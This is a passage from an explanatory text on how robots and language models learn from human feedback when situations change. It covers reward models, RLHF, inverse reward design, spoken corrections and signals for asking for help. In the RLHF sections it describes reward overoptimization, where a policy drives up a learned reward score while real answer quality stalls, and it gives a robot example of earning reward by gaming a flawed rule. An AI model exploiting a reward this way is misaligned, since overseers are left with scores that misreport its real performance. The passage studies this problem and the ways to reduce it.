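MacGlashan and colleagues produced this unlearning on a real wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for driving forward.

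Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly. With feedback $f$ and learning rate $\alpha$, it adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In COACH, any positive signal, however weak, makes the action more likely, and any negative signal makes it less likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used the teaching strategies COACH was designed for.

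MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH reaches a local optimum if people's feedback matches the advantage. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally with advantage feedback and two other kinds. They proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

Relative feedback could be useful after a robot moves to a new home. If the robot can't open a door with a push latch, its owner may praise it for just touching the right edge of the door, and COACH would treat this as progress. But a recorded score of +3.6 describes an action only in relation to the robot's policy at the time, so old ratings are hard to reuse. The person must also be there while the robot learns, which is impractical if learning takes thousands of hours.

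### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced the amount of human feedback needed by training a reward model to score the agent's behaviour when no person was rating it. They asked people to compare two short clips of behaviour, because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons should also be less affected by rising standards, because someone who judges both clips more harshly will usually still prefer the same one.

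The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to every step. If $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$ are the sums over clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the summed rewards of two options, A and B, to predict the probability that a person prefers A. Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's sum is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. If the model gave A 73%, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless answer would not distort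 the model too much.

Their training loop has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning updates its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of one or two seconds from this behaviour. It shows a person the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, and the person picks one, calls it a tie or skips the pair.
3. The reward models train on all the comparisons so far, and their normalized average becomes the agent's new reward.

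With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

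### Early comparisons against continuing ones

In part 2 of the loop, people keep judging the agent's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training in one version and throughout training in the other. Both versions used 700 comparisons on the robotics tasks and normally 5,500 on the Atari games. A program made the choices using the true reward, so human error played no part.

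The version that used only early comparisons performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies ran extremely long and repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that losing points is bad but little about how to win them.

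As the agent improved at Pong, it reached situations that the reward model had not seen, although the rules and the goal stayed the same. This resembles self-induced shift, except that the agent got there by improving. The remedy resembles DAgger, since people judge the situations that the learner now reaches. Because the game itself did not change, this result is not evidence that continuing comparisons would help with new objects or rules.

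Some recent work still freezes the reward model before training the policy. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a navigation task, but multiplies the learned reward by 0.1 or 0.2 before adding it to the environment's reward. This should limit the damage from a wrong prediction, but it requires a reliable environment reward.

### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

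The same problem occurs on a larger scale in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to human comparisons of its answers. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. As training continues, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

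Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain this as distribution shift. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average error of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on answers from the current policy $\pi_i$. Let $\theta_1$ be the best possible parameters for answers from the original policy $\pi_1$, and $\theta_i$ the best for the current one. Then

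$$L_i(\theta_1) \ge L_i(\theta_i)$$

The two sides are usually unequal once the policy has changed, because a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly and fits best where it has data. Even unlimited comparisons of the original answers would not make the two sides equal.

The household robot could have this problem too. If it often spills tea at first, the rule "an upright mug is good" will rank nearly all the early clips correctly. Once the robot stops spilling, the rule no longer separates good clips from bad ones. The robot could then earn a high predicted reward by standing in the hall with an upright mug.

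The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, with implicit ones, which derive the score from the language model's own probabilities. The implicit models were less accurate when the wording changed, but did as well or better when the subject area changed. A good result on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be accurate on a new subject.

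### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose to keep the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble current behaviour. For a question $s$ with a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}$$

A comparison counts four times as much if the current policy is twice as likely as the original to give each of the two answers. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, the original reward model ranked pairs of actions less and less accurately as the policy changed. Reweighting the comparisons restored its accuracy on actions close to the new policy's.

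In the language experiments, a larger reward model stood in for people, both to label the answers and to judge the final policies. The table shows how often it preferred a policy's answer to a reference answer:

| Task and language model | Standard RLHF | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
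| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

These gains are substantial for summaries, but they measure the policy and do not directly show how accurate the reward model was. The method also changes the KL penalty to compare the policy with its version at the start of each stage instead of with the original policy. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6%, the new penalty with the old reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came without any correction to the reward model, although each figure is from a single run.

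Ackermann and colleagues also kept the weights nearly equal, because very uneven weights make training unreliable. They raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a pair of answers that had become a million times more likely counted only about 1.4% more.

Reweighting also needs relevant examples in the old data. If none of the owner's comparisons involves a push latch, no choice of weights will teach the reward model to judge one.

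### Fresh labels, ensembles and pessimism

Collecting new comparisons avoids this problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, labelled by a seven-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The reward models being trained had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so that they would imitate the labelling model imperfectly, as reward models do when they learn from real people.

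After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point (beyond a KL divergence of about 200) collapsed to negative scores on the large reward model. After four rounds, every way of updating the learned reward model kept the scores positive even at that distance. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained. Wolf and colleagues also compared the score distributions of the learned and large reward models. In every round, the mismatch between them grew again once the policy had moved far enough, and it grew fastest in the first round.

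Training on all the pooled comparisons worked better than training on only the latest batch or on a mixed sample of the same size. This may simply reflect the amount of data, because by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as either alternative.

Another approach is to combine the reward models from different rounds. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, and another answer 3, 3 and 3. An ensemble that takes the average ranks the first answer higher, 4 to 3. A pessimistic rule that takes the lowest score ranks the second higher, 3 to 1, because a single high score may be wrong. With the small reward models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the models' parameters into one model brought a clear gain over using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, the ensemble and the pessimistic rule did much better and came close to pooling by the fourth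 round. Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, and three models trained without any examples of a push latch may all be wrong about it in the same way.

Even with a newer reward model, policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. The evidence comes from small language models, but it suggests that new comparisons may work poorly for a robot that has already spent weeks practising bad behaviour.

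*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for unusually high scores with little independent support, and checking whether a policy also improves on tests that do not use its reward model. The owner can run such a test by counting the mugs on the shelf.

All these results assume that people's preferences stay the same. If the goal changes, training on old and new comparisons together can do harm. Suppose the robot has 3,000 old comparisons that favour the cupboard over the open shelf and 1,000 new ones that favour the shelf. A reward model fitted to all 4,000 will predict a 75% preference for the cupboard, a reward difference of about 1.1, so the robot will keep using the cupboard. Training on only the new comparisons would correct this but lose what the model learned about spills from the old ones. The owner would have to tell the robot which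 of her old judgements no longer apply.

### Asking before the agent gets there

Continuing comparisons have another drawback, which is that the agent must do something before anyone can judge it. If the robot has never carried a knife near a child, its owner has no clip to reject. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) asks about imagined behaviour instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe three steps:

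1. The agent records behaviour in the training environment, such as random movements, and learns a model of how that environment works.
2. The program uses this model to invent sequences of events. A person labels each transition good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of reward models trains on the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied.
3. The agent plans its actions with the learned reward and the learned model of the environment.

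In step 2, the program looks for four kinds of sequence. Some make the reward models disagree, which shows where they are uncertain. Some have a very high predicted reward, so that the person can catch behaviour that only looks good to the model. Others have a very low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger, and the rest are as different as possible from earlier questions. For an objective $J$, the program searches for the sequence $\tau$ that maximizes

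$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how likely the sequence is under the learned model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the questions realistic, and a small one allows stranger ones.

In a simple navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training but in the opposite corner, close to a trap, during the test. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used feedback only on places the agent visited in training, did not learn to recognize any unsafe states. Their agents never succeeded in the test and had a failure rate of 75%. ReQueST also did better in a car racing game, where training and test starts were alike.

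The best setting of $\lambda$ depended on the task. Navigation needed $\lambda = 0$, so that the questions could cover places the agent could not easily reach. Racing worked best when the questions had to be consistent with the learned model. Strange questions are also harder for people to understand, but these experiments could not measure that effect because they used only simulated users.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later applied ReQueST to a 3D object-collection task in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), with all the data from human contractors. They learned the model of the environment from safe human behaviour instead of random movements. The resulting agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

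These results go further than the Pong test, because the reward model learned about situations before the agent entered them. But in the navigation task only the starting point changed, while the trap, the goal and the effects of each action stayed the same. A program that learned how a kitchen works from pull-open cupboards is unlikely to generate a realistic push latch, so it would probably never ask the owner about one.

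### Judging is not instructing

Suppose a cloth catches fire on the stove while a robot is cooking. The owner can tell the robot that backing away was better than continuing to stir, but the robot doesn't learn from that comparison to turn off the gas and cover the pan. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical comparison, and the policy then needed more training before the answer affected its behaviour. If the owner says "bad" while the robot is acting, the feedback reaches it sooner, but the robot still doesn't know which of the remaining actions is right.

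More comparisons help only if one of the clips contains the right action. A robot that experiments in a simulator may eventually cover a burning pan, and a person can then mark that as the better response in a single comparison. In a real kitchen, the owner has to take over or tell the robot beforehand what to do about a fire.

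## Can people tell an agent what matters in a new situation?

The robot's owner can tell it what its goal depends on, as well as what to do about a fire. If the mugs were above the sink in every training kitchen, more training in kitchens like those can't show the robot whether its goal is the mugs or the place above the sink.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$, an agent can't learn the weight of a feature that never varies in training. Each feature $\phi_i$ measures something such as the distance to a laptop, and the weight $w_i$ gives its importance. If a feature has the same value $c$ throughout training, it adds $w_i c$ to the reward of every possible behaviour, so the ranking of behaviours is the same whatever $w_i$ is.

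### The written reward as evidence

Designers run into this problem when they write a reward, because they check it only in the situations they think of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, she knows those standards only implicitly. The robot infers the true weights $w$ from the written weights $\tilde w$ and the training environment $\tilde M$:

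$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about $w$. The number $\beta$ represents how good a designer the robot assumes she is. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. A candidate $w$ therefore gains probability if the behaviour produced by the written reward scores higher under $w$ than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

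Suppose a training map offers two routes to a target, six squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Each dirt square costs 1. The designer can write a cost of 3 or 1 for grass, and she writes 3, which sends the robot along the dirt. If grass truly costs 3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so with $\beta = 1$ the chance that she would write 3 is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6} + e^{-12})$, or 0.998. If grass truly costs 1, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the chance is 0.119. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 89% sure that grass costs 3.

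Now suppose each square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The training map has no lava, so these values never enter the calculation, and each keeps its probability of one third. In use, the robot meets a map with three squares of lava on the direct route and a detour over eight squares of dirt:

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
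|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Dirt detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The written reward gives lava a weight of 0 because the designer never thought of it, so a robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximizes average reward does the same, because an average doesn't reflect the uncertainty. A cautious planner compares the worst cases and takes the detour. It would take the same detour if the unknown squares were gold worth +10 each, and would lose 38 points by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

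Worst-case planning also needs a sensible zero point. If someone measures the features so that one option scores zero on every feature, that option's worst case is always zero, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every candidate reward function. Comparing each option with the average features seen in training worked best in the tests.

These tests used a grid world called Lavaland, where training maps consisted of dirt and grass and test maps also contained 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when they had no lava detector, only 50 numbers per square whose distribution depended on the terrain. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava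 for a target, and the others because they had to infer the reward from squares that were already classified. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether people write rewards the way the method assumes.

### Showing the person what would have worked

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, consider a robot that has trained with ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. She sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position caused it. Their method narrows this down as follows:

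1. The person watches the failure and demonstrates the task once.
2. A program edits features of the scene, such as colours and shapes, and looks for the smallest change after which the existing policy would act almost as the person did.
3. The person sees this counterfactual, for example the robot successfully fetching a ceramic mug from the same place, and says whether the difference should matter.
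4. If it shouldn't, the program copies her demonstration with every known version of that feature, and the policy trains on the copies by imitation.

One answer can replace many demonstrations. In a test environment with 81 colours, telling the robot that colour doesn't matter lets it turn one demonstration into 81. But only the owner can say whether the material of the glass object matters. If she thinks of the object as a cup, it does, and the robot shouldn't learn to ignore it.

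In the user study, twenty people each worked on 12 tasks in three simulated settings: a simple navigation task, a grid world with keys and doors, and VIMA, where a robot arm moved objects on a table. They named the feature they thought had caused a failure and said whether it should matter to the task. People identified the right feature significantly more often with the counterfactual than without it in all three settings (p < .001), and the difference was largest in VIMA, which had the most features to choose from. Peng and colleagues call the design between-subject, but they describe each participant answering first without the counterfactual and then with it, so part of the improvement may come from answering a second time.

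When the feature mattered, as in "go to the blue object", people correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore a feature its user cared about.

To test adaptation, Peng and colleagues retrained policies on varied demonstrations and measured their performance on ten new versions of each task. To simulate people's feedback, a program varied the right feature as often as participants had identified it and otherwise picked one at random, so no robot was retrained on a participant's own answers. Policies did better when the feedback was more accurate, and best when the program always varied the right feature. A program also supplied the demonstrations, which in a real home would have to come from the owner.

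### Asking about a feature by name

A robot can also ask about a feature before failing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The method compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that optimize it and in simulations that don't. If a feature varies as though the person ignored it, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations.

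Twelve people tested this on a real arm. They gave three demonstrations per task after a bare request, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, or after an explanation that named the feature. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test movements:

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in normalized reward |
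|---|---|
| Bare request | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

The gain is small but statistically clear. It reflects both the explanation and the extra weight the method gave the named feature when learning from the new demonstrations. Watching the robot helped no more than a bare request, which suggests people struggled to tell from its movements what it had misunderstood.

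The person can also volunteer the information. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine demonstrations with sentences such as "stay away from the laptop". A large language model reads the sentence and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalizes the learned reward $r$ if it changes when a supposedly irrelevant number does:

$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\bigr|$$

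Here $\ell$ is the sentence, $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. A penalty is safer than deleting the numbers marked irrelevant, because the language model may mark one wrongly. If the person says only "stay away", the language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path and infers what she was avoiding. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that learn from language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

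### Corrections in words during the task

A spoken correction can also immediately change what the robot does. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies HG-DAgger with sentences as the corrections instead of movements. One policy looks at the scene every few seconds and gives a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", and another turns the instruction into movement. When a person says "move a bit to the left", their words replace the instruction. The system saves the correction and later trains the instructing policy on it, while the movement policy stays fixed.

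Shi and colleagues tested three tasks on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials per condition. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. The ranges below cover the stages of each task:

| Task | Success before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training, with no person helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a bag | 0–65% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
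| Prepare trail mix | 20–55% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Clean a plate | 60–85% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

These are large gains from words alone, but the robot can only carry out movements it has already learned. The training data included corrective movements that operators recorded after watching the robot's typical mistakes. An owner who says "push the door" can help at a push latch only if the robot already knows how to push doors.

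Later work shows that policies that accept language don't always use the words that matter. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the noun in an instruction often reduced success at the original task only slightly on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The effect was larger where the tasks differed mainly in their goals. A robot that fetches the milk whatever noun it is given is relying on the scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), the instruction instead triggered a memorized movement. When objects stood 20 to 30 cm from their training positions, the released policy reached the named one in only 16 of 143 episodes. Strengthening the link between the word and the image raised this to 67.

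*RoboThink* (2026) tests changed instructions directly, and the results show how much depends on when the correction arrives:

| Test | Success without the added step | Added step | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests | 57% | Help with the instruction, besides feedback on the motion | 73% |
| Corrected task after the robot has started another | 7% | Undoing its movements first | 91% |
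| Corrected object ("the milk, not the butter"), two policies | 71% and 47% | Undoing its movements first | 100% for both |
| Two objects named the wrong way round | 52% | Undoing its movements first | 88% |

The robot evidently could do the corrected task, since it usually succeeded after retracing its movements. But its wrong start had carried it into states from which it had never learned to do that task. The change of goal had produced something close to self-induced shift, and the verbal correction updated the goal but left the robot in those states. An owner who notices the mistake late may need to send the robot back to where it started before correcting it.

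A correction can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) turns one sentence into a brief push on a fixed policy's movements, lasting half a second or less in its two illustrated examples. If the policy fails with probability $p$, the correction rescues a share $\rho$ of the failures and spoils a share $b$ of the successes, the net gain is

$$\Delta = p\rho - (1 - p)b$$

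With invented values of $p = 0.4$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, success rises by 14 percentage points, compared with 20 if we counted only the rescued failures.

Some of those failures would have disappeared on a second attempt without any correction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) compared corrections with plain retries for vision-language-action models. For the public versions, adding a correction recovered fewer failed episodes than trying again. Poor advice is an unlikely explanation, because in a manual check 44 of 50 corrections identified the true cause and the robot could have carried out all of them. Gains from spoken corrections are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also let the robot retry without advice. It is also unclear how far one correction carries over to other tasks. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) sets out a study of this question. People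 correct a robot as it places a cup upright on a table, and the robot can reuse the saved skills to place a box on a shelf.

### Choosing between goals that fit the data

An agent can also keep several explanations of the training data and let a person pick one. *Goal Misgeneralization* proposes that an agent keep every function that does well in training and defer to people wherever these functions disagree. Functions that disagree in useful ways are hard to get because networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn the same simple rule.

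*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to learn different functions that all fit the training data, then choose between them. Suppose every training photo shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A network with two outputs, called heads, learns to label these photos correctly with both heads. It also learns to make the heads' predictions statistically independent on unlabelled photos from the new setting, which include cows in the desert. One head may then come to recognize animals and the other backgrounds. A person labels a few photos on which the heads disagree most (one cow in the desert can be enough), and the program keeps the more accurate head.

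They tested this on bird photos in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land during training. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, the method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained in the ordinary way. With four labels from the new setting, it also beat two retraining methods that used 128. It did less well on celebrity photos, where it reached 55.0% on the lowest-scoring group and an older method reached 81.1%, though that method needed group labels to tune its settings. These are classification tasks, where a wrong guess doesn't change the next photo.

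*CoinRun* applies the same idea to the agent that runs past the moved coin. A company's proprietary algorithm compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person only has to look at an image typical of each and choose. The agent then practised in the new levels with the chosen reward and collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards collected it in 65.42%, so choosing one added about six points. The standard agent collected it in 59.13%. The experiment had no user study, and choosing between two images is easy when one of them shows the coin.

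### Can people name what matters?

All of these methods assume that the person knows which feature matters, and several give her a list to choose from. Peng and colleagues tested this assumption in a pilot study with five people, who had to select the relevant features in VIMA without seeing any counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two chose too many features, such as including the colours for "pick up the flower and put it on the pan" because they weren't sure how the robot would use them. The other three chose too few. For "put it on the blue pan", they selected the goal's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything but a pan.

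Five people are too few to measure how common such errors are, but the improvement with counterfactuals suggests that people recognize a relevant difference more easily than they think of one. Merker and colleagues' study suggests the same. Participants heard all four objectives at the start and again before each condition, yet their demonstrations improved the learned reward only after the robot had named the objective it was unsure about. In the study, the explanation always named the right feature, but a real robot would sometimes name the laptop when it had misunderstood the objective involving the cup. The person might then demonstrate the laptop objective more carefully and the cup objective less carefully.

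### When the agent lacks the feature

A person may name the right feature and still fail to help because the agent cannot represent it. Suppose a sensor describes each square of terrain by a single number, with 1 for dirt, 2 for lava and 3 for the target. Any reward proportional to this number that favours the target over dirt also favours lava over dirt. Since all the plausible candidate rewards favour lava over dirt, a cautious planner detects no risk, and a robot that asks only when its candidates disagree never asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about describing terrain by its colour values. In their harder version of Lavaland, the robot could avoid lava without a detector only because the raw numbers still distinguished lava from other terrain.

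The other methods have the same weakness. Two heads can't disagree about something their shared network leaves out, and the CoinRun agent's network may leave out the coin. Merker and colleagues' robot can ask only about features on its list, which a person or a language model must supply. In Peng and colleagues' study, the correct answer was "none" when the cause, such as a moved object, was not on the list. From that answer, the robot can learn that it lacks a feature, but not which one.

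Correcting the robot's movements doesn't solve the problem either. If its camera image is too coarse to distinguish a push-latch door from one that pulls open, both doors are the same state to the robot. The owner would label that state "push" at one cupboard and "pull" at the other, and the policy would learn a mixture of the two. She would have to fit a better camera, or put a coloured sticker on every push-latch door and correct the robot again.

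## How can an agent tell that it needs help?

If push-latch doors and ordinary doors look identical to the robot, it has no reason to ask its owner about them. When it can see a difference, it still needs a rule for deciding whether the difference is worth a question. Usually, a program calculates a number from the agent's network or observations at every step, and the agent asks for help when that number crosses a threshold. The rule works only if the number depends on the differences that are worth asking about.

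### Four warning signals

A policy network usually gives each possible action a probability. If it gives "pull" 97% and three other actions 1% each, it strongly favours one action. If all four get 25%, it has no preference. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.17 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. A simpler version looks only at the probability of the most likely action. Other signals compare several networks, compare the observation with the training data, or predict whether the attempt will succeed. Each can raise false alarms and miss real problems:

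| Signal | What the program measures | When the robot asks needlessly | When the robot fails to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out action distribution | How evenly the policy divides probability among actions | Two routes around a chair are equally good | The policy gives "pull" 97% at a push latch |
| Disagreement among networks | How much the actions of separately trained policies differ | The policies prefer different but equally good routes | All of them learned to pull |
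| Distance from the training data | How unlike the training observations the current one is | A coloured lamp changes the image but nothing else | The new door looks like an old one |
| Estimated risk of failure | A learned prediction of success from the current state | The prediction is too pessimistic | The prediction comes from doors that opened when pulled |

The signal's raw values mean little by themselves, so researchers often set the threshold by percentile. They run the agent in a familiar environment, record the signal at each step, and pick the level that it exceeds in, say, 5% of steps. The agent will then ask for help about 5% of the time in similar surroundings, and should ask more often in unfamiliar ones if the signal works.

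### Combining unfamiliarity with risk

A robot can need help in a state it knows well. Placing a mug between two wine glasses may be routine, but a small error breaks something. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore use two signals and let the robot request a takeover if either is high:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and several policies each train on a different random sample of the demonstrations. Where their proposed movements vary widely, the program treats the state as unfamiliar. Hoque and colleagues call this novelty, although the environment need not have changed.
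2. A second network estimates the discounted probability $Q$ that the robot will reach its goal from the current state. The risk is $1 - Q$.
3. If either signal exceeds its threshold, the person takes control.
4. The robot gets control back once its proposed movement is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds keeps control from passing back and forth.
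5. After each episode, the policy trains on the person's actions, and the risk network trains on everything that happened.

The person sets $\alpha_h$, the share of steps in which the robot should request help. At $\alpha_h = 0.01$, each signal's threshold is the level it exceeded in 1% of the states the robot had already visited. Because either signal can trigger a request, the total share can exceed $\alpha_h$. In the main experiment, unfamiliarity triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

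This budget limits how often the robot interrupts, but not how long the person then has to work. Hoque and colleagues define the full burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per episode, $L$ the time lost in switching control there and back, and $I$ the average length of a takeover, with both times counted in steps.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All methods started from 30 demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, request help when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the person's. With HG-DAgger, the person decides. The table gives training effort per successful episode and the success of the finished policies:

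| Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without unfamiliarity | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
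| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted less often than the earlier methods, but the person controlled about 42% of the steps, twice as many as with HG-DAgger. The policy therefore had more human actions to learn from, which may explain some of its lead. The extra actions can't explain all of the lead, since the version without the unfamiliarity signal used nearly as much human control and succeeded only 49 times.

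By the formula above, ThriftyDAgger's burden was $0.88L + 43.6$ and HG-DAgger's was $1.49L + 20.3$. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch to the person and back wastes more than about 38 steps. But the formula ignores the time that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching, which matters most when one person looks after several robots. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks and people found 33.0 pairs of cards on average, compared with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots and could not play, and the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks.

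In a smaller test, a real surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ring task, the ring started in random positions, but the cylinder never moved and the rules never changed. The results show that a robot can recognize self-induced shift and delicate moments in a task it has practised, but not that it would recognize a new kind of latch.

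### The CoinRun agent asks for help

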